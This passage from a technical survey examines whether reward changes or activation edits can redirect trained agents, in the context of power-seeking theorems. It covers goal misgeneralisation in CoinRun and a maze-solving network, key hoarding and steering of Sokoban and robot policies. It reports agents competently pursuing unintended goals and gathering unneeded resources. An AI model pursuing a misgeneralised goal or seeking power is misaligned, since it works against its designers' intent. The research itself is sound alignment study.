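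Resets bring retraining closer to training from scratch, but resetting only the last few layers leaves the features in the earlier layers intact. The replay buffer would also contain rewards from the old reward function, and the developer would have to recalculate them. A cleaner experiment would train agents on each permuted reward function with new random weights, an empty buffer and many seeds.

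That design would be wrong for developers who always start from one pretrained model. The model is then a fixed part of their training process, so a test should start every run from it. If the model leans towards B, its bias doesn't undermine the theorem's conclusion. If it leans towards A, the result depends on whether the usual amount of training overcomes that preference for most permutations of the reward.

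## Function approximation: what a network does where it was not trained

A policy stored in a table has a separate entry for every state. Training changes only the entries for states the agent visits, so in an unfamiliar state the agent acts as it would have before training. Modern agents instead use neural networks, which compute the action in every state with the same weights. An update in one state therefore also changes the policy in others, including states the agent has never seen. Researchers call this function approximation. It allows an agent trained on some mazes to solve new ones, but many policies can earn the same rewards in training, and which of them the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

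### How an update reaches an unvisited state

Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and its score for going right is w · x, where x lists the features of the current state and w lists the weights. A REINFORCE update in state x adds c · x to the weights, where the number c depends on the action the agent took and the return that followed. The score in another state x′ then changes by

c · (x · x′)

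Some environments use one-hot inputs: each state is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that state. For two different states, x · x′ is then zero and the update has no effect on x′, just as in a table. If the states share features, training in one can change the policy in the other. In a deep network, small updates work in much the same way, with the gradients of the score f taking the place of the features:

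c · (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′))

The return in c comes from an episode the agent played, so if the agent never goes to x′, the reward there has no influence on what it learns. Shared weights still carry what the agent learned elsewhere over to x′.

### When a network is a symmetric learner

For some networks, relabelling the inputs makes no difference to learning. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, studied networks that learn to classify examples. They call a learning algorithm 𝒜 equivariant under a transformation g if

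𝒜({g(xᵢ), yᵢ})(g(x)) = 𝒜({xᵢ, yᵢ})(x)

On the left, the algorithm trains on transformed inputs with their original labels yᵢ and makes a prediction for a transformed input. On the right, it does both with the original inputs. Because training involves chance, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution.

Fully connected networks, in which each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every input, are equivariant under any reordering of the inputs. If the inputs and the starting weights are reordered in the same way, each input is still multiplied by the same weight, so the outputs and updates stay the same throughout training. When the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the reordered start is as likely as the original. This holds for stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian (normally distributed) weights and for Adam, a popular variant that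 adapts the step size for each weight.

The proof is about supervised learning, where the training data are fixed in advance. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data, but one can extend the argument. Start one run in an environment M and another in a relabelled copy, φ·M, with matching weights and the same random numbers. The first actions agree, so the next states and rewards correspond, and so do the updates that follow. Repeating this at every step gives

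P(φ·X | φ·θ, φ·M) = P(X | θ, M)

For a learner to be symmetric, this equation must hold with the same environment on both sides, so the relabelling must leave the environment's transitions and starting state unchanged. If the relabelling also swaps actions, such as left and right, that swap must not change the distribution of the network's random output weights.

Suppose a cherry lies three steps to the left of the start and an apple three steps to the right. Exchanging the two branches leaves this maze unchanged, so a fully connected network with one-hot inputs learns to fetch either fruit equally well, averaged over seeds. A ghost one step from the start cannot be exchanged with either fruit in this way, whatever the network, because it lies at a different distance.

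With one-hot inputs, training also gives the network no average preference between unvisited states. Exchanging two states that never occur in training leaves the training data unchanged, so an equivariant algorithm must treat both alike on average. Li, Zhang and Arora give an example in which such a network generalises poorly. Each input has a single non-zero entry in one of d positions, and the correct label is the sign of that entry. After fewer than d/2 training examples, a network trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights gives the wrong answer at least a quarter of the time. A deep network can still carry over learned behaviour to new states, because all states share its later layers. If going right was best in every state it visited, it may also go right in an unvisited state, regardless of what is there.

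Most game-playing agents receive pixels instead of one-hot states. A fully connected network would learn equally well if someone reordered the pixels of every image in the same way. Exchanging cherries and apples is different, because no single reordering turns a cherry into an apple wherever it appears on the screen.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they are not equivariant even under scrambling of the pixels. This is a large part of why they learn well from images. In a task from Li, Zhang and Arora, a learner must distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them in a one-dimensional image. With 10,000 pixels, any algorithm whose learning does not depend on pixel order needs at least 1,000 examples to reduce the error to one eighth with a probability of seven eighths. A small convolutional network can reach zero error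 with the same probability after five examples. The bias towards local patterns makes learning from pixels practical, but it also makes some goals easier to learn than others.

A convolutional network can still be symmetric between colours, though not between shapes. If its starting weights treat the red and blue channels alike, swapping the two channels in every image makes no difference on average. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured objects in mazes. They left blue goals out of the second stage of training because, by this symmetry, the results would have mirrored those for red.

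### Rewards that resemble noise

If a designer can give each screen of a game its own reward, most permutations of those rewards assign both high and low rewards to screens that look almost identical. Turner and Tadepalli remark that typical reward functions of this kind would look like random noise to a person. A network applies what it learns about one screen to similar ones, which doesn't help if their rewards are unrelated.

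*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested agents on tasks after multiplying the reward in some regions by random numbers between −1 and 1. In one task, the network could not memorise the random rewards even with only 100 training seeds. It learned from the true signal that remained, and its performance collapsed when the experimenters randomised every region. In another task, Thrower, the agent memorised the rewards on its training seeds but increasingly failed on new ones.

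Both results make the flip condition harder to meet. If a network cannot learn the permuted rewards, its inductive bias determines where the agent ends up. If it memorises them, the permutation redirects the agent only in situations close to those the network has memorised.

Turner and Tadepalli's item-based reward for Montezuma's Revenge avoids this problem. They note that such a reward, with only four coefficients, trains competent policies more easily because it follows regularities in what the agent sees. Every permutation of the coefficients still rewards recognisable items. But this reward guarantees only that at least three times as many coefficient settings favour leaving the first room as favour staying, a far smaller ratio than a separate reward for each screen would guarantee. The theorem's largest majorities therefore come from reward functions that networks learn poorly. Still,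 with three swaps, more settings favour leaving than staying if each swap fails on fewer than two thirds of the settings that favour staying and the swaps lead to different settings.

### CoinRun

A reward function can be easy for a network to learn and still leave the goal ambiguous. If two features always occur together in training, the agent cannot tell from the rewards which one the designer cares about. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent that received correct rewards throughout training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning.

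Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and there is no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. They trained a convolutional network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

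When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often, and higher shares reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the training levels, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

Different parts of an agent's network can learn different targets. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values near the end wall and that a visible coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the policy kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases, which indicates that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

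These experiments show what some reward permutations would do, although they did not permute rewards. Suppose one reward function pays 10 for touching the coin and nothing for reaching the end, and another pays the reverse. On the original training levels, both events happen at the same place and moment, so the two functions give the same rewards and produce the same policies. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs to the end under either function. For this pair of outcomes, swapping the rewards does not change what the agent does, just as it would not for the chooser that always dies.

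*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but pursuing one does very badly by the standard of the other in some new situation. The proof constructs an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal everywhere. This agent is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so a training process may produce it if the process guarantees only that the agent is capable and does well in training. The proof does not establish how often this happens, which depends on the network's inductive bias. Later work on the power-seeking theorems considers the whole set of goals compatible with training.

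In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Gathering more of a resource than it needed resembles power-seeking, but the agent learned to value keys because they were scarce in training. Counting reward functions would not have predicted this behavior.

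Researchers can find such mistakes in some kinds of policy by inspection. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. Its case study uses a small grid in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The resulting tree solves that grid, but reading it shows that the agent has not learned the general task of finding the goal.

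### Which feature a network follows

A simplified version of CoinRun shows how the strength of a feature can determine what a network does where it was not trained. The coin and the end of the level are each to the agent's left or right. The network has one input for each, which is +a or −a for the coin and +b or −b for the end, with plus meaning right. The weights start at zero, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving towards the coin and 0 for moving away.

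If the coin and the end are always on the same side in training, every expected update is a positive multiple of (a, b), and the weights become (ca, cb) for some positive c. When the coin is on the left and the end on the right, the score for going right is

c · (b² − a²)

The agent therefore tends to go to the end of the level if b is larger than a, and to the coin if a is larger. Suppose that b² is three times a². When the agent goes the correct way in 99 per cent of training levels, it goes to the end in 91 per cent of levels with the coin on the opposite side. Training it to 99.9 per cent raises that 91 per cent to 97, so more training on the same levels strengthens the unintended preference.

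If a small share α of the training levels has the coin and the end on opposite sides, the agent eventually learns to follow the coin. When b² = 3a², the training time this takes grows roughly as 1/α², so if those levels are ten times rarer, the agent needs about a hundred times as much training.

Brown and Young measured such preferences in convolutional networks trained with PPO. Each training maze contained one rewarded object, which was a cross, diamond, plus or ring coloured red, blue or black. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on one object followed by another, with three million steps per stage. They then placed every agent in new mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

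The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, even though they had never been rewarded for choosing between two. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and in 90 per cent of the other pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

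Brown and Young predicted these preferences by fitting a model in which each feature has its own learning rate. The model divides the rewarded object's value among its features, as the simplified CoinRun calculation does. For example, if crosses had a learning rate of 3 and red a rate of 1, training on a red cross would give a black cross three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring one quarter. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

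These results are evidence that changing the reward can redirect an agent in situations outside its training, though not equally well towards every object. The experiment used only one network design and trained each agent once. The preference for shape may not be general. In a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

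### Training on levels that separate the goals

Developers can prevent goal misgeneralisation if training includes enough levels in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls these distinguishing levels and proves that a small share of them may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is α. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it can stop with this agent. The agent could still lose more than half the possible return after deployment if most levels it meets there are distinguishing.

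Minimax-regret training instead aims to minimize a policy's worst regret over all levels, where regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An adversary chooses levels where regret is high, so if a mouse runs to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, the adversary will give it more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has no regret on any level, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε of return on any mixture of these levels.

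Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with two approximations of this ideal, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. Agents given ordinary training misgeneralised until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of three grid games and 1 per cent in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when the share was 1 per cent. The strongest method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to levels. When it used exact calculations of the best possible return, it was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

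Outside small games, the best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly. When ACCEL had to estimate it from experience in a game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The adversary could not select distinguishing levels if none appeared and ACCEL's changes to levels could not create them. When the changes could create them, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even if none of the starting levels were distinguishing.

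*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) identifies another weakness of minimax regret. Once the agent's regret on the worst levels is as low as it can be, the adversary may keep choosing those levels even though the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refinement that lets the agent keep learning in such cases.

Regret-based training gives the reward more influence by adding situations where pursuing different goals earns different rewards. It relies on the reward being correct in these rare situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be in practice.

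### Permuting rewards outside the training data

An agent may meet something new after deployment, however thoroughly it explores its training levels. Suppose it then faces ten possible outcomes, one of them shutdown, and none of the ten occurred in training. The designer could have assigned ten different rewards to these outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, leaving all other rewards unchanged, and training would have produced the same policies with the same probabilities in each case. The flip condition therefore fails if the network's way of generalising favours shutdown, and holds only trivially if it favours the other nine outcomes.

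Permutations that move rewards between visited and unvisited states can affect the trained agent, but only by changing the rewards on visited states. If training always visits the same four of ten states, there are 5,040 ways to assign ten different rewards to those four. Each assignment results from 720 permutations, all of which train identical agents. The parameter that matters for such a process is the reward on the visited states, so a test that counts permutations of the full reward function counts the same training run many times.

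A designer can still influence behaviour in new situations by rewarding features that those situations share with the training levels, as the preferences of Brown and Young's agents show. Additional data can help even without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was trained on the standard levels, where the coin is at the end, and then continued to learn on the test levels without any reward information. It learned to pursue the coin correctly.

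In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, and this data can outweigh the rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, agents performed well and safely even when trained on rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true ones. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the data do not cover, so the agent has an incentive to stay close to recorded behaviour. If the recordings mostly show agents that stay alive, training may favour survival under almost any permutation of the rewards. The orbit-level tendency would then hold because of the data, even though changing the reward could hardly redirect the agent.

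## Steering a maze-solving network and other trained agents from the inside

Rewards can shape a network only during training. Afterwards, researchers can still redirect some agents with activation edits, which change the values a network computes as it runs but not its weights. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this on one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their work on goal misgeneralisation. Mini and Grietzer's team could often send the agent to a location they chose by changing a single value.

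### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The agent is a mouse in a maze. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, but at every step it sees the whole maze as a 64×64-pixel image. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The mouse started at the bottom left and got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. In every training maze, the cheese lay somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right.

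Mini and colleagues tested the network on mazes where the cheese could be placed anywhere. Sometimes the mouse reached the cheese, and sometimes it passed the turn toward the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. In some mazes it reached neither.

To find out what made the difference, they ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that forced a choice. In these mazes the cheese was outside the training region, and the routes to the cheese and to the corner parted at some point, which they call the decision square. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to. The distances were:

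- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to fetch the cheese.

The third distance is an odd predictor, because the behaviour of an agent that maximises discounted reward should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network is more likely to go to the cheese when it looks close. The evidence for this is thin, because removing the third distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and its coefficient is negative in the regression on three features but positive in the one on six. Removing the cheese's distance from the corner lowers accuracy much more, to 75.9 per cent.

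The network therefore has at least two targets, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. A mouse that went to the corner and stopped there would often have missed the cheese in training, whereas running to the end of the level in CoinRun earned the full reward. A commenter on the team's original blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, concludes that the network did not learn a goal "compatible with training", meaning one that would have earned the maximum reward during training.

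### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each grid is a rough map of the maze. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven whose high values moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, for example, the values are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

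A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test whether the eleven channels affect the mouse's behavior, Mini and colleagues copied their values from a run on one maze into a run on another, then let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other place.

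They did this for 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly convey the position of the cheese, but also something else about the maze.

A second measurement is less clear-cut. It averages the change in action probabilities over every open square of thirty mazes.

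| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the first group, as expected. But those channels also changed behaviour more than the others did when the cheese stayed put, which the hypothesis does not predict. Mini and colleagues admit the result is weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely right. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also point out that many small changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares.

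### Moving the target with one number

The simplest edit imitates channel 55's response to cheese. The experimenters choose a target square, find the cell of the 16×16 grid that lies over it, and set that cell's activation to +5.5 each time the network runs. They leave the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged, and the later layers compute the action as usual. They chose the value 5.5 by trial and error on a single maze. The mouse often goes to the chosen area and ignores the real cheese, though sometimes it doesn't respond to the edit, just as it sometimes doesn't respond to real cheese. A second version sets one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

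To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct path from the start to each square. If that path takes t steps, passing through states s₀, s₁, … with actions a₀, a₁, …, its normalised path probability is

P(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

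This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions, which keeps long paths from scoring low merely because of their length. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels.

Neither figure is the chance that the mouse reaches the target. Suppose a mouse twenty steps from its target takes the correct action with probability 0.7 at every square and otherwise stands still. It scores 0.70 and always eventually reaches the target. A second mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.99 at nineteen of the squares, but with probability only 0.001 at the square where the path forks. It also scores 0.70, but it almost always takes the wrong turn at the fork.

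Results were worse for squares further from the path between the start and the top-right corner, but the unedited network is also less likely to go to those squares. Editing seven of the channels raised the score above that baseline at every distance, so the edit had some effect throughout the maze but could not always overcome the network's tendency to go to the corner. In the comments on the original post, a member of the team guessed at success rates that nobody had measured for edits to about eleven activations: about half the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right.

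Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of finding cheese that they had not identified.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

Another group of edits changes the whole layer at once. To make the "cheese vector", the experimenters ran the network twice with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They subtracted the second set of 32,768 activations from the first and used the difference at every later step. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares the terms don't cancel, so the edit isn't guaranteed to work.

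The experimenters computed the "top-right vector" in a similar way. They altered a maze so that the mouse could get further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. They tried both vectors in both directions at the decision squares of 100 mazes.

| Edit | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
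| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised Mini and colleagues, who had thought the two might interfere.

Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse keener to reach the cheese, which it should have done if the vector measured how much the mouse wants cheese. The original post suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, and that adding it provides no new information because the network already detects the cheese. It fits this explanation that, in many mazes, subtracting the vector makes the mouse behave just as it does when there is no cheese. A vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about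 two squares of its original position. There are exceptions, including one maze in which subtracting the vector and removing the cheese lead to different behaviour.

A reader raised the same issue about channel 55, which might hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Editing the channel would then change that belief but not the agent's goal. One of the team replied that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Another commenter added that any motivation must consist of simple operations like these. The retargetability conditions concern only where the mouse ends up, so they apply on either reading. But if the reader is right, the edit is equivalent to moving the cheese, and it reveals little about whether the network could have learned to seek something else.

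An edit closer to the output changes the mouse's direction instead. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up post from July 2023, examines channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, whose high values make the mouse go up. At decision squares where the channel was highly active, the mouse went up in more than 99 per cent of mazes with the cheese in the training region, and going up nearly always led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95 per cent of mazes, but in most of them this led to the corner. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese at the bottom right from 40 to 52 per cent. The mouse rarely needs to go up in such mazes, so the gain confirms the channel's effect but doesn't show that the edited network is better in general.

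Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, independently examined a pretrained maze network. In a maze without cheese, the mouse still headed for the top-right corner. When it started in that corner with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10 per cent. They found no channel in the early layers that responded specifically to the cheese, which is consistent with channel 55 lying deeper in the network. These observations come from single mazes and agree with the account of two competing targets, but they do not test the edits.

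### The retargetability conditions for an edit

Turner and Tadepalli's conditions apply to any parameter that someone can permute, so the position of the edit can replace the reward function. Let θ be the setting that determines which cell of channel 55 gets the value +5.5. A permutation moves that value to another cell, so the orbit has one setting per cell. The function f is the probability that the edited network takes the mouse to a given set of squares.

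Two of the three conditions are easy to meet. First, permuted settings must be allowed, so if Θ contains only cells that lie over open squares, the permutations must move the edit between those cells. Second, different permutations must lead to different settings, and they do if we count cells rather than squares. In each direction, 16 cells cover 25 squares, so two neighbouring squares can share a cell, and targeting either one makes the same edit.

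The flip condition holds only for some choices of A and B. Suppose an edit can target any of ten cells, one of them in the top-right corner, and the mouse goes to that corner whenever an edit fails. Let A be the corner and B the other nine cells. If the edit works everywhere, nine settings send the mouse to B and one sends it to A. If it works at only five of the nine cells in B, the split is five to five, because the four failed edits also send the mouse to A.

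Now let A be a spot at the bottom right that no edit can make the mouse visit, and let B contain the corner. No setting favours A, so the conditions hold trivially, even though the experimenters have less control over the mouse.

The published scores describe the direct path to one square and do not compare two destinations, so they cannot be used to determine how large a ratio the real network would give. One could measure it by running the edited network many times for each cell and recording where the mouse ends up. Even a high ratio would not indicate power-seeking, because with the cheese removed, the mouse can walk back from any square, so reaching one destination never prevents it from reaching the others.

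### Fifteen networks, one reward

All these edits change a network after training, whereas the claim about advanced reinforcement learning is about what training with different rewards would produce. The maze networks also provide a little evidence on that.

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze-solving networks. During training, the cheese for network n was somewhere in the top-right n×n region. Mini and colleagues used network 5 in most of their experiments. Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. The other thirteen did at least sometimes, and Mini and colleagues fitted their three-distance regression to each, using about 550 mazes per network. In all thirteen, the mouse was less likely to fetch cheese that was more steps away or further from the top-right corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square was again a less reliable predictor,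 with a coefficient that was negative for nine networks, zero for three and positive for one.

Changing the training region therefore changed what the networks pursued, though the corner still mattered. The coefficient for distance from the corner was no closer to zero for network 15 than for network 5, even though network 15's training region was nine times as large. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of such coefficients. Some of the variation may also be due to the random seed, since there was only one network per region.

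This comparison is closer to what the theorem requires, because each network came from its own training run. But all fifteen were trained with the same reward function, which gave 10 for reaching the cheese, and only the mazes differed. The regions were also all in the same corner. To permute the reward, one could put cheese and a second object in every maze, give a reward of 10 for reaching one and nothing for the other, then swap the rewards and train again with many seeds.

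The fifteen sets of mazes show how much the effect of such a swap can depend on the data. The mazes for network 1 always had the cheese in the top-right square, so replacing the reward for reaching the cheese with a reward for reaching that square would have made no difference. The same is true of the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. For network 15, the two rewards would have differed in most mazes.

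### Sokoban: changing the route

Researchers have had more precise control over agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them. The agents use DRC, a recurrent convolutional network that runs several rounds of calculation before each move. They learn to plan, even though training gives them no explicit model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe has a list of weights for each answer, such as "left" or "never". To change the agent's plan, the researchers added the weights for the desired answer to the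 activations at that square.

They tested this on 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 where a box could. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They added "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and added the direction of the long route at the start of that route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

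| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | From random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | From random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, scaled to a similar size, did better than one might expect, and their results varied widely between vectors. The evidence is strongest in layer 3, where the gap is more than 70 points for both kinds of route. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that most simple levels of this sort do not require long-term planning, and evaluates its probes on harder ones.

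Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan in their DRC network can be read without probes. Particular channels stand for particular directions, and a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. The researchers edited these channels to change the agent's next action, and measured success over 10,000 moves. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86 per cent of the time. Editing those for agent movements worked 53 per cent of the time, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Editing the channels that hold the immediate next action worked more than 98 per cent of the time, as expected, because these channels are close to the output.

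They also removed the channels' memory of earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that store paths reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the other 37. When they multiplied the weights that extend a path from one square to the next by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They mostly analyzed one network, but they found the same kinds of channels and weights in four others with different seeds.

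These edits change the agent's route. In Bush and colleagues' successful trials, the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the edits moved the agent from A to B if those are sets of routes, but not if they are sets of final positions. The results are good evidence that a network can store a plan separately from the skill of carrying it out, but the edits did not change the agent's goal.

### Robot policies

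In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of models that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They steered two such models, OpenVLA in simulation and π₀ on a physical arm, without fine-tuning or any reward signal.

Editing a robot's policy can also damage the skill the edit is supposed to leave alone. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) describes edits that make a pretrained multi-robot navigation policy safer. The edits had to preserve the activations related to a robot's own dynamics, because otherwise the policy could output commands that the robot was physically unable to carry out.

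Finding a quantity inside a network also does not mean that changing it will change behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a robot policy from which probes could recover the relevant information about the scene more than 99 per cent of the time, but which failed at the later step of turning that information into action. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) therefore fixes a feature at a large value while the policy runs, much as Mini and colleagues did with channel 55, to test whether the policy uses it.

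### Edits calculated from a reward

In the work described so far, researchers chose which activations to change by hand or with a probe. A reward function can also determine the edit, which makes the method more like retraining.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small network to reach a goal in a grid with an upper and a lower route. Only after training did they introduce a preference between the routes, as a new reward. They then calculated an edit v for the activations h in the same way that REINFORCE calculates an update for the weights:

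v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here G is the return under the new reward, b is a baseline and o is what the agent observed. Adding a multiple of v to the activations makes well-rewarded actions more likely, and leaving it out restores the original policy.

They compared this with methods that contrast the activations from runs along the two routes. The simplest, CAA, adds the difference between the average activations for each route. The cheese vector is the same kind of difference, taken between two versions of a maze. COAST and K-Steer are more complex.

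| Method | Upper route, when preferred | Lower route, when preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| CAA | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

The contrast methods fail because the network has no memory. At the square where the routes split, the agent observes the same thing whichever way it is about to go, so the difference between its activations is zero. Any difference comes from later squares, after the agent has chosen. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares two different observations.

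This experiment also comes close to testing the flip condition with a reward as the parameter. If the upper route gives a reward of 1 and the lower route −1, swapping the rewards reverses the sign of every return. If the baseline also changes sign, v becomes −v. The swap changed which route the agent usually took, by almost the same margin in each direction. However, there were only two routes, so n is 1 and the theorem would guarantee only an even split. The unedited agent also used both routes often, so the edit did not have to overcome the kind of strong bias that can trap a policy during training.

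Poupart and colleagues also combined edits, as Mini and colleagues had done with their two vectors. They calculated a separate edit for each of three chess tactics in a network trained to imitate human players, using 40 puzzles per tactic and a reward of 1 for the correct move. On new puzzles, a single edit made the correct move about 1.5 times as likely on average, and all three together made it about 2.2 times as likely. All three edits rewarded good moves, so the experiment did not test conflicting objectives.

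A fixed vector cannot respond to what happens during an episode. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that adjusts a robot policy's activations over time, rewarding it for both the desired behaviour and completing the task. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) takes a similar approach with teams of robots, training a second policy to edit the activations of a frozen navigation policy.

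Training the second policy alongside the frozen one is a training process in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because it takes in a reward function and returns an agent. Every run begins with the same navigation skills and biases, as it would if developers always started from one pretrained model. The reward differed between target behaviours, but so did the second policy's observations, which were suited to each task.

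## Language models: what changes when the training reward is changed

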